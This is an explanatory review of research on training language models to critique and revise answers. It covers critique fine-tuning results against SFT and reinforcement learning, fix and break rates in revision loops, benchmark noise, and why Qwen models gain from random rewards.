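# Training one language model to critique: effects on first answers and on repeated revision

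## Critique, revision and how improvement is measured

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, answers questions by generating text. It can also write a critique, which judges an answer right or wrong, explains why and sometimes suggests a repair, and a revision, which is a new answer written after seeing the old one. A model with these abilities might be able to improve its own work without outside help, and researchers have tried to train models to do so, with uneven results. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to write critiques and found that the models' first answers improved, but a model trained this way did not gain when it checked and redid its own answers.

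### The loop

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems that researchers often use to test models. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and yogurts cost $5.00 for four. How much does he spend on yogurt in 30 days?

Suppose yogurts are sold at four for $5, and the model answers that 60 yogurts cost $300. It then writes a critique explaining that the answer is wrong because $5 buys four yogurts, not one. Finally, it revises the answer to $75, since 60 yogurts make 15 sets of four at $5 per set. One critique and one revision make up a round, and the first answer is round 0. In a second round, the model would critique and revise the $75 answer. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds, or when the model finds nothing left to fix. Direct inference means asking the model once and keeping its first answer.

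A round of revision can also make an answer worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave this same yogurt problem to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which calculated $75 on its first attempt. When they then told it to review its answer and find problems, it flagged an error in a correct calculation.

Researchers train models for these tasks in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect pairs of a prompt and a target text, and adjust the model's parameters to maximise log P(target | prompt), the log-probability of the target given the prompt. To teach answering, they use a question as the prompt and a worked solution as the target. Critique fine-tuning (CFT) is SFT in which the prompt contains a question and an answer, and the target is a critique of that answer. The targets often come from a teacher model, usually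 a stronger one. The answers being critiqued need not be the model's own.

Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model writes several attempts, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics the usual score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit this method with improving models from poor to near-perfect results in some mathematics competitions within a year. But they point out that a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning and still receive the full reward, and that a proof has no final number to compare.

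### One model as author, critic and reviser

Using one model to answer, critique and revise takes fewer resources than using separate models, because there is only one set of parameters to train, store and run. The model can also use what it learns as a critic when it writes an answer, which is the only reason to expect critique training to improve first answers. But gaps and errors in its knowledge affect both tasks too. A model that has learned a false formula will use it to solve a problem and again to check the solution.

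*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for this worry. The researchers had nine language models judge other models' answers, and measured how far judge and author tended to make the same mistakes. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84, and a weaker link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A model judging its own answers is the extreme case of this similarity.

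Models sometimes fail to correct their own errors even when they are able to, however. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 when it seemed to come from the user, but let it stand when it seemed to be the model's own. Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower for "own" errors than for the user's. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, which shows that these models could correct the error but didn't start to do so. Planted errors are a special case, though. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is consistent with the simpler explanation that the model often doesn't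 know better.

All this matters for oversight, the task of checking what AI systems produce when people cannot check it all themselves. Early work on critique kept people involved in the checking. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), human evaluators found more flaws in answers when they had a model's critiques. Assessing its own work demands more of a model. Shao and colleagues found that their proof-writing model, before they trained it for self-assessment, tended to call its proofs correct even where a separate checking model easily found flaws, so an overseer would have learned very little from its self-assessments.

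### What prompting alone achieved

Before training models to critique and revise their own answers, researchers tried prompting them to do it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one unmodified model with separate prompts for the first answer, the feedback and the revision. The model could see its earlier attempts and feedback, and the process ran for up to four rounds.

Revision produced large gains on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue responses 74.6% of the time and its original ones 25.4%. Scores on mathematical word problems barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the critique. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the gain rose above five points when an outside source identified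 the model's wrong answers. Where revision worked, most of the benefit came early. Scores for speeding up code, averaged over three models, rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then to 27.9 and 28.8 in the next two.

Huang and colleagues challenged the reasoning results. They used the same three steps (answer, review, answer again) for at most two rounds, and tested two versions. In one, the experimenters used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was correct, as some earlier studies had done. In the other, the model had only its own judgement. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

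| Model and test | First answer | Round 1, no key | Round 2, no key | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The impressive gains depended on the answer key, and without it every model ended with lower accuracy than on its first answers. GPT-4 faced only 200 questions per test, so its four-point drop in round 1 on GSM8K is a net loss of eight correct answers, but accuracy also fell for two further models and with the alternative review prompts that the team tried. The collapse of GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA probably has a cause specific to that test: the wrong options look relevant, and asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

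Huang and colleagues made two more complaints about how people had measured improvement. The first is that a revision loop uses several model calls, and should be compared with using the same number of calls to answer the question repeatedly and take the majority answer, a method known as self-consistency. On GSM8K, a majority vote over nine answers reached 88.2%, while a debate between copies of the same model reached 83.0% with nine responses. The second is that the first prompt can be less clear than the feedback prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to use a long list of given words, but only the feedback prompt clearly asked for all of them. When Huang and colleagues put that request in the first prompt, the model's first answers covered 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

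These models are old, and newer ones do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models and found the clearest gains on SAT, a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On SAT, the models revised their answers without writing a separate critique first, and revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. On a hard test of expert knowledge, the strongest model gained about one point. The study did not compare revision with a vote using the same amount of compute, so Huang and colleagues' objection about compute still applies.

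### Fix rate and break rate

The answer key in Huang and colleagues' experiment did one simple thing: it stopped the model from changing answers that were already right. To see how much that matters, let *a* be the share of answers that are correct when a round begins. In round 0 this is first-pass accuracy. The fix rate ρ is the probability that a round turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the break rate δ is the probability that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total and the round repairs a fraction ρ of them; right answers make up *a* and the round spoils a fraction δ. So:

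change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)ρ − *a*δ

Suppose a model has accuracy *a* = 0.80, and in each round of revision it fixes a fraction ρ = 0.10 of its wrong answers and breaks a fraction δ = 0.03 of its correct ones. Accuracy then changes by 0.20 × 0.10 − 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.020 − 0.024 = −0.004. It falls slightly, even though ρ is more than three times δ, because the model has four times as many correct answers to break as wrong answers to fix. A round raises accuracy only if ρ/δ exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%. With an answer key, δ is zero, so revision cannot lower accuracy.

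In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how many answers a range of open models fixed, and how many they broke, in one prompted revision. Four of the results are below. BoolQ tests models on yes/no questions about a passage of text.

| Model | Test | *a* | ρ | δ | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
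| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models have the same fix rate. The larger one breaks correct answers less than a third as often, yet only the larger one loses accuracy. This comparison calls for caution because the tests differ, and wrong answers are easier to fix on BoolQ, where any change to a wrong yes/no answer makes it right.

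The net change in correct answers can also hide changes to individual answers. In another of Zhang's runs, Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 correct answers to 1,216 by fixing 27 and breaking 31. OLMo-3-7B stayed at 533, and none of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When asked to keep or change each of its 1,319 answers, the model explicitly kept 869, and the procedure kept another 432 by default. ρ and δ also depend on how the request is worded, not only on the model. On BoolQ, Zhang found that more forceful instructions to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

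Some papers report fixes and breaks as shares of all questions, which are easy to mistake for ρ and δ. Stav and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 13.25% of all its answers on one multiple-choice reasoning test. Only 35% of its first answers were right, so δ was about 38%.

### Better first answers and better revision

"Critique training works" can mean that it raises *a*, or that it raises ρ or lowers δ. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, which used direct inference without revision, CFT beat the best ordinary SFT by 3.5 to 10.4 points on average, depending on the starting model.

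Training can raise first-pass accuracy while reducing the gain from revision. If each round of revision corrects 10% of wrong answers (ρ = 0.10) and spoils 3% of right ones (δ = 0.03), a model with a first-pass accuracy of 0.70 gains 0.009 from one round. If training lifts first-pass accuracy to 0.80, the same round lowers accuracy by 0.004, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. The trained model still finishes ahead, at 0.796 against 0.709. Accuracy after the last round is therefore not enough to show whether training improved the first answers or the revisions.

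### The tests, and how coarse they are

This research often uses three benchmarks. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. AIME is an American high-school competition with two 15-problem papers a year, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. According to Vals AI, the median entrant solves four to six of the 15 problems. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. The hardest 198 questions form GPQA Diamond. The best models answer nearly all of that subset correctly (GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*), but the small models common in critique-training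 studies still have plenty of room to improve on these tests. Wang and colleagues' best model scored 39.4% on GPQA and 20.0% on AIME 2024.

A 30-question test is so small that each question is worth 3.3 points, and a model that samples its answers at random will not solve the same questions each time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on the smallest tests. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

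The problem is worse for revision, because ρ and δ are each measured on only part of the test. A model that scores 80% on AIME gets six questions wrong, so fixing one answer moves its measured ρ by 17 points. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran Self-Refine on AIME 2024. GPT-4o rose from 13.3% to 20.0%, fixing three answers and breaking one, while the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 20.0% to 13.3%, fixing one and breaking three. The loss of 0.4 points in the worked example is about an eighth of one AIME question. With one run per question, a test would need roughly 11,000 questions for a loss that small to be two standard errors from zero.

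## Critique fine-tuning: objective, data and first-pass results

### Training on critiques, testing on answers

In ordinary SFT, a model practises the task it will later face, which is answering questions. In CFT it practises critique instead. Wang and colleagues gave the model a question x and an answer y that might be wrong, and adjusted its parameters θ to maximise the log-probability of a teacher model's critique c:

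log P(c | x, y; θ)

The answer y appears only in the input, and the model is not trained to reproduce it, so the training data can include wrong answers without teaching the model to write them.

At test time, the model receives only the question and an instruction to reason step by step, and the researchers score the first answer it writes. The score therefore depends on P(y | x), the model's distribution over answers to a question. Training raises P(c | x, y), and the objective does not include P(y | x), which changes only because the model uses the same parameters to write critiques and answers.

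*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui et al., 2026) notes that dialogue systems in 2016 already learned to predict a teacher's reaction to an attempted answer, and that this improved their answers.

### The 50,000 critiques

The questions come from WebInstruct, which was collected from educational and quiz websites. About 65% are mathematics, and the rest include business, physics, chemistry and the humanities. Language models extracted and tidied the answers, but nobody checked them. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 question-and-answer pairs and prompted GPT-4o to explain briefly whether "the student" was correct and to end with a verdict of right or wrong.

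In one example, the question is how mitosis, the division of a cell into two identical cells, helps to maintain life in organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The stored answer lists growth, tissue repair, the replacement of old cells and reproduction, and says under reproduction that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o accepted most of this but objected that eggs and sperm come from meiosis instead, and gave the verdict "wrong". SFT on the original data would train the model to repeat the mistake, whereas CFT trains it to write the objection. Even this showcase critique is too broad, because plants make eggs and sperm by mitosis from cells that already have half the usual number of chromosomes.

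GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so more than half of the target critiques confirm the answer and explain why it is correct. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues put the error rate in the same pool of answers at over 50%. If both figures are right, GPT-4o accepted a fair number of wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues inspected 50 critiques by hand and found flaws in roughly 20%, where GPT-4o had rejected correct steps, missed errors or explained something imprecisely. With a sample of 50, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. In one case, the stored answer gives the wrong roots for 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5, and GPT-4o approved them after inventing a step that leads to them. The published correction is also wrong, because it keeps an earlier mistake that gives b² − 4ac as −213 instead of −167.64; the correct roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86. The inspectors missed this mistake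 even when writing up the example, so 20% may be an underestimate.

### CFT against imitation

Wang and colleagues compared CFT with three versions of SFT, each on 50,000 WebInstruct items. The first SFT version trained on the original answers, including their errors, the second only on answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and the third on new answers that GPT-4o wrote to the original questions. They started from three seven-billion-parameter base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The figures are average percentage accuracy on six mathematics tests, from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

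| Starting model | No fine-tuning | SFT, original answers | SFT, checked answers | SFT, GPT-4o's answers | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

SFT on GPT-4o's answers is the fairest comparison for CFT because both use the same pool of questions and the same teacher, and differ only in whether the model trains on answers or critiques. CFT scores 3.5, 11.8 and 6.7 points higher.

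Part of that lead exists because SFT lowered scores. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.4% before any fine-tuning, 77.4% after learning to imitate GPT-4o's answers and 70.8% after imitating the checked ones. A model already trained on a lot of good mathematics can evidently get worse by imitating another model's solutions. But CFT also improved on the models' scores before fine-tuning, by 7.2, 11.2 and 19.3 points.

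The gains were uneven. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CFT beat the best SFT score by 16.6 points on Minerva-Math, a set of university-level science problems, but by only 0.9 on GSM8K, where it scored slightly below the original model. On AIME 2024, CFT beat the best SFT score by one question with this model and did not beat it with the other two. The overall result doesn't depend on lucky questions in the small tests. Without AIME and the 40-question AMC 2023, another school competition, the average lead over the best SFT rises to 4.6, 11.2 and 7.1 points for the three models.

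Wang and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report by its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample from the MATH test, and then counted MATH among their six results. This makes the MATH scores a little too high, because each is the highest of several noisy scores. They applied the same rule to SFT, so most of the bias should cancel in the comparison, and the effect is far too small to produce the gap they saw. For most of the training run, CFT scored about 80% on MATH, against 70% for SFT on GPT-4o's answers and 60% for SFT on checked answers. CFT also levelled off early, after about 30 steps of 512 examples, when the model had seen less than a third of the data.

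The CFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also averaged higher over seven tests than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (48.1% to 44.6%), which its developers trained from the same base model on 2.5 million examples. Two thirds of that lead comes from GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which cover science and other subjects as well as mathematics, while the Instruct model scored higher on MATH (83.6% to 80.2%). The range of subjects in WebInstruct could explain this pattern just as well as the critiques could.

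### Cost against reinforcement learning

SimpleRL is an open replication of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. It starts from the same model as CFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the two can be compared directly. CFT took 8 GPU-hours (eight processors for one hour) and SimpleRL took 1,152. On five tests, CFT averaged 50.2% and SimpleRL 50.9%, while a variant of SimpleRL with no preliminary imitation stage averaged 48.9%. CFT was ahead on Minerva-Math and AMC. On AIME 2024, CFT solved six of the 30 problems and the two reinforcement learning models solved eight and ten. The comparison includes results on MATH-500, which was also used to select the CFT model.

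The 8 GPU-hours do not include the compute GPT-4o used to write the 50,000 critiques. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward needs questions with known answers but does not need a stronger model. CFT therefore passes on some of a strong model's ability to a weaker one with little training compute. A developer with no stronger model to learn from could not get the same improvement in 8 GPU-hours.

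### What the ablations changed

Wang and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Each time, they started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged scores over the same six tests. AceMath is a curated collection of worked solutions.

| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's critiques of WebInstruct answers (standard CFT) | 57.1 |
| Shorter critiques only | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers | 55.1 |
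| Standard critiques mixed with 50,000 AceMath solutions | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini's critiques of WebInstruct answers | 52.0 |
| Standard critiques and AceMath solutions in two stages | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o's answers (best SFT on WebInstruct) | 50.4 |
| 50,000 AceMath solutions alone | 49.7 |

Scores fell by 5.1 points when the smaller GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o as the teacher. Even so, learning from GPT-4o-mini's critiques worked slightly better than imitating GPT-4o's answers.

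CFT could have benefited from length alone, since critiques tend to be longer than answers and so give the model more text to learn from. When the team kept only critiques about as long as ordinary SFT targets, CFT lost 1.9 points but stayed 4.8 points ahead of the best SFT. About half of that drop comes from two questions, one on AIME and one on AMC, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

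The source of the answers made little difference either. Training on critiques of the model's own attempts worked about as well as training on critiques of WebInstruct's answers, though it scored 9.2 points lower on Minerva-Math. One might have expected the model's own attempts to work better, because they contain the mistakes it actually makes.

Adding ordinary SFT data from AceMath to the critique data lowered the score from 57.1 to 54.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that learning to imitate conflicts with learning to critique. Dilution would explain the drop just as well, since AceMath alone scored 49.7 and the mixed run landed a little above the midpoint of the two separate runs. Either way, the gains from the two kinds of data may not add up when they are combined.

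### One problem and 600 critiques

Since CFT levelled off so early, it made sense to ask how little data it needs. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, cut the number of problems to one. Their best results came from a problem about wind. The pressure on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed, and at 8 miles per hour the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. What speed gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet? (The answer is about 12.7.)

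Ten open models wrote ten solutions each. Seven commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then critiqued all 100 solutions, producing 700 critiques. The team removed 43 as incorrect or inconsistent and trimmed the rest to 600. The filter missed at least one faulty critique, which the team prints as an example. In it, the critic model checks a solution's answer of 12 by calculating 1,728 × 4 ÷ 256. The result is 27, but the model writes 32, the figure in the question, and calls the solution completely correct.

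These are the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B over six tests, the same as in the earlier study except that AIME 2025 replaces GSM8K.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 27.3 |
| SFT on 600 correct solutions to the wind problem | 22.9 |
| SFT on a full set of 40,900 problems | 28.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on one problem | 40.2 |
| CFT on 600 critiques for the wind problem | 42.2 |

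CFT reached 75% on MATH-500 in about 5 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning on one problem needed more than 120 to reach a similar score. The CFT figure again excludes the compute used by the seventeen models that wrote the solutions and critiques. The evaluation was more careful than in the first study. The team averaged 32 runs of the AIME and AMC tests, and chose among saved models using 500 MATH problems outside MATH-500.

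The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests, because the untrained model's score depends on the evaluation settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 32.2% under more careful settings, which would reduce the gain from 14.9 points to 10.0. CFT's narrow lead over reinforcement learning comes entirely from Minerva-Math, where CFT scored 40.4% and reinforcement learning 27.9%. On the other five tests, the two methods average 42.5% and 42.6%. The three other models in the study gained between 4.2 and 11.7 points from one-problem CFT.

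The choice of problem made some difference. The untrained model scored 49 out of 100 on the wind problem, as graded by Qwen3-32B, another language model. CFT on two easier problems, where the untrained model scored 93 and 83, gave averages of 37.9% and 38.7%. CFT on a much harder problem, where it scored 10, gave 36.3%. Wang, Nie and colleagues conclude that a problem of moderate difficulty is best because it yields a mixture of right and wrong attempts to critique. That is plausible, but it rests on only one such problem.

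The method also worked outside mathematics. The team trained the same model on critiques for a single problem from one of three logic tasks, then tested it on all three. Training on one problem about causes and effects raised accuracy on that task from 24.0% to 41.5%, compared with 27.5% for SFT. It also raised accuracy on a task about ambiguous pronouns from 5.0% to 25.0%. Accuracy on the pronoun task was highest, at 28.3%, after training on a problem in calculating with times and dates, while training on a pronoun problem gave 24.2%. The difference is five questions out of 120, so it may be chance. Because training on a different task worked about as well, the model probably did not learn much about pronouns.

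### Are critiques just solutions in disguise?

The least surprising explanation for these results is that critiques contain worked solutions, which would make CFT a form of SFT with added commentary. A teacher often has to find the right answer to reject a wrong one. In the one-problem study, the teachers had instructions to give the correct solution whenever the student's was wrong. Light and colleagues note that in a related method, too, the target can include a full corrected derivation even if the student's attempt is only input.

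Solution-only targets worked worse than critiques in both studies, even when GPT-4o wrote the solutions, and training on 600 correct solutions to the wind problem left the model worse than before. If the explanation above were complete, solutions alone should have worked at least as well.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, using AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. The agents handled airline and retail customers and shopped in a simulated online store. An expert model marked each wrong action, explained the mistake and supplied the right action. The researchers kept the wrong action in the input and trained one copy of each model on the explanation alone and another on the right action alone. At test time, neither copy received or wrote any critiques. The copy trained on explanations did better in all eight combinations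 of model and environment, by 5.0 points on average. One gap of 17.7 points raises that average, and the median is about 3.

This is good evidence that explanations add something to corrections, but it does not show that corrections are irrelevant. An explanation of why an action was wrong can easily reveal the right one, and the expert had seen the reference actions. When Zeng and colleagues withheld those actions from the expert, success on the customer-service tasks fell by 7.5 points on average. Both copies were also still trained on the model's own correct actions, at a tenth of the weight, so the training was not purely on critiques.

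Other experiments confirm that the content of a critique matters. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) uses critiques to guide the training of a model to refine its answers. Specific critiques beat generic ones by 1.5 points on MATH-500 and 5.0 on AMC 2023, and irrelevant critiques did worse than generic ones on AMC. Light and colleagues doubled the training weight of some parts of an explanation. Doubling the weight of corrections raised the share of coding problems solved from 50.6% to 54.4%, and doubling the weight of evidence raised it to 54.2%. The problems came from the training set and the model had only one update, so these results are suggestive at best. They fit the view that corrections help and that the reasoning around them helps about as much.

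### Does it help to see many attempts?

A model might also learn from seeing one problem attempted in many ways. This could matter in the one-problem study, but it explains the original result poorly, because that result came from a broad set of 50,000 items, not from repeated attempts at a few problems.

Variety alone is not enough, since the score fell in the SFT comparison, which also used 600 texts about the wind problem from the same seven commercial models. But that comparison included no wrong attempts, so it cannot separate the benefit of reading critiques from the benefit of seeing mistakes. Variety does seem to help once critiques are present. CFT averaged 42.2% with solutions from ten models. When all 100 solutions came from a single model, it averaged 37.6% or 38.7%, depending on the model, so most of the gain remains.

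### Bringing out ability the model already has

Wang, Nie and colleagues favour the explanation in their title, that critique training "unleashes" reasoning ability the model gained in its original training. One problem about sails cannot teach the geometry, number theory and university science in the tests, so if accuracy still rises by ten points, the model must already have had most of the necessary knowledge.

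Three other findings support this interpretation. Reinforcement learning on a single problem, which supplies no explanations, took the same model to almost the same level. In other experiments cited in the paper, random or incorrect rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math models but not Llama or OLMo models. About a third of the 14.9-point gain from one-problem CFT disappears when the untrained model gets a better evaluation.

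One worked example suggests that CFT brings out step-by-step reasoning. The problem is to find the average of the two smallest positive solutions of 14u ≡ 46 (mod 100). The untrained model wrote a Python program it could not run, made up the output and answered 56. After 50 steps of CFT, by which point it had gone over the 600 critiques more than 40 times, it worked through the algebra step by step and got the correct answer, 64. It also ended with "Conclusion: right", the closing phrase of the critiques, though nobody had asked for a verdict. The habit of working step by step may have carried over from the critiques to its answers, as the phrase did.

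If this explanation is right, CFT should do little for models whose ability earlier training has already brought out. Wang, Nie and colleagues report mixed results on strong reasoning models. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), training a long-reasoning model on the WebInstruct critiques lowered its performance.

It also suggests that a stronger teacher might not be necessary, and Light and colleagues tested something close to this. Their model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempted software tasks, wrote explanations of what had gone right or wrong, and trained on those explanations alone. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming tasks, its score on fresh attempts rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, without any explanations to read. Reinforcement learning reached 48.0%. A version of CFT with critiques from a stronger OpenAI model reached 46.0%, nine more tasks than the untrained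 model solved. Light and colleagues suspect that text from another model suits the learner less well than its own. The 16-task gap between their method and CFT is not large, and they had more reason to tune their own method. Still, the model improved without a teacher, though it had feedback from running code, which a model answering a mathematics question lacks.

They also examined how learning to explain mistakes affects the model's actions. The model isn't trained to predict the recorded actions, but it has to attend to them to predict the explanation, so training can change how it represents them. After ten updates, 32% of correct steps in old attempts had become more likely, compared with 21% of incorrect steps. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 44% and 45%. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, judged which steps were correct. After one update, the model's predictions had changed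 more in its reasoning than in its tool calls, and most near the start of an attempt. This is consistent with the idea that explaining a mistake changes how a model approaches a problem, not just the step that went wrong.

The best-supported explanation for the Qwen models is that CFT brings out ability they already have, but this does not explain why training on critiques does so when training on correct solutions does not. The original CFT model did not gain from checking its own answers, so the reason cannot simply be that the model becomes a reliable checker. Zeng and colleagues list a theory of why critique targets help as an open problem. Two useful experiments would be to train on bare verdicts of right or wrong and to train on critiques with every corrected step deleted. Neither CFT study reports trying these.

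## How the gain depends on the starting model and on the training target

### The same critiques on other models

CFT raised the average scores of the three base models that Wang and colleagues tried by 7 to 19 points. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues applied CFT to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. When they trained it on 100,000 critiques from a larger Llama model, its average over five mathematics tests barely rose, from 41.3% to 41.5%. With the original 50,000 GPT-4o critiques it reached 43.5%. Training it to imitate the larger Llama's answers gave 43.7%, so critiques had no advantage over ordinary SFT on this model.

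The same team also tested the published CFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had been trained on those GPT-4o critiques. Before this training, Llama and Qwen had similar averages on the four tests that both took, 30.3% and 32.2%. Training on the critiques raised Llama's average by 2.5 points and Qwen's by 24.7. Llama, unlike Qwen, had already had instruction training, so part of Qwen's gain may have come from instruction training of any kind.

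Other models with earlier fine-tuning also gained little or nothing. CFT added 2.0 points to Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and less than one point to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, while S1.1-3B, a small reasoning model, got slightly worse.

The best training questions also differed between models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better with critiques of WebInstruct answers (57.1%) than with critiques of answers from MetaMathQA (53.3%), a collection of reworded GSM8K and MATH problems. Llama did better with MetaMathQA (45.5%) than with WebInstruct (41.5%). Half of Llama's difference comes from four AMC questions, and the two studies used different teachers, so this is only weak evidence that the data should suit the model.

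The worst result comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek made it by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions from its R1 model. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* reports that training on the WebInstruct critiques cut this model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.6% to 44.8%, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell by only one problem, from 83.3% to 80.0%, so it could still solve nearly as many problems, but less reliably.

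The paper attributes the poor result to the short reasoning in GPT-4o's critiques. This explanation is consistent with the other runs, in which training on long critiques from R1 raised accuracy to 60.2% and training on long solutions from R1 raised it to 59.2%. For this model, the style of the training text mattered far more than whether it was a critique or a solution.

### Why Qwen models improve so easily

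Reinforcement learning with random rewards had improved Qwen2.5-Math models but not Llama or OLMo models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such work, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. If random rewards can produce most of the gain, a higher score on this model is weak evidence of what the training taught it.

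One explanation is that the model had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model did so for any problem.

Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. This kind of training limits how far an update can move the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word), for instance to within 20% of its old value, and corrects the probability when it passes a limit. A token with probability 0.85 can pass only the lower limit, 0.68, because the upper limit, 1.02, is above the maximum probability of 1, so every correction raises it. A token with probability 0.5 can pass either limit, and the corrections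 roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model was already likely to write, which on a memorised problem is the right answer.

Qwen's base models score much lower when a question is put in a chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply), because their original training did not include such a template. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent learning on MATH-500 only brings it back to the score it gets without the template.

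Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, so that the model could not have memorized the answers. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

Some researchers doubt that contamination is the main cause. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that the bias from the probability limits is too small to teach a model anything. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 trained on identical answers with identical random rewards got different results, so the quality of the sampled answers cannot be the whole explanation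 either. The question is still open, but according to all these studies, much depends on the starting model.

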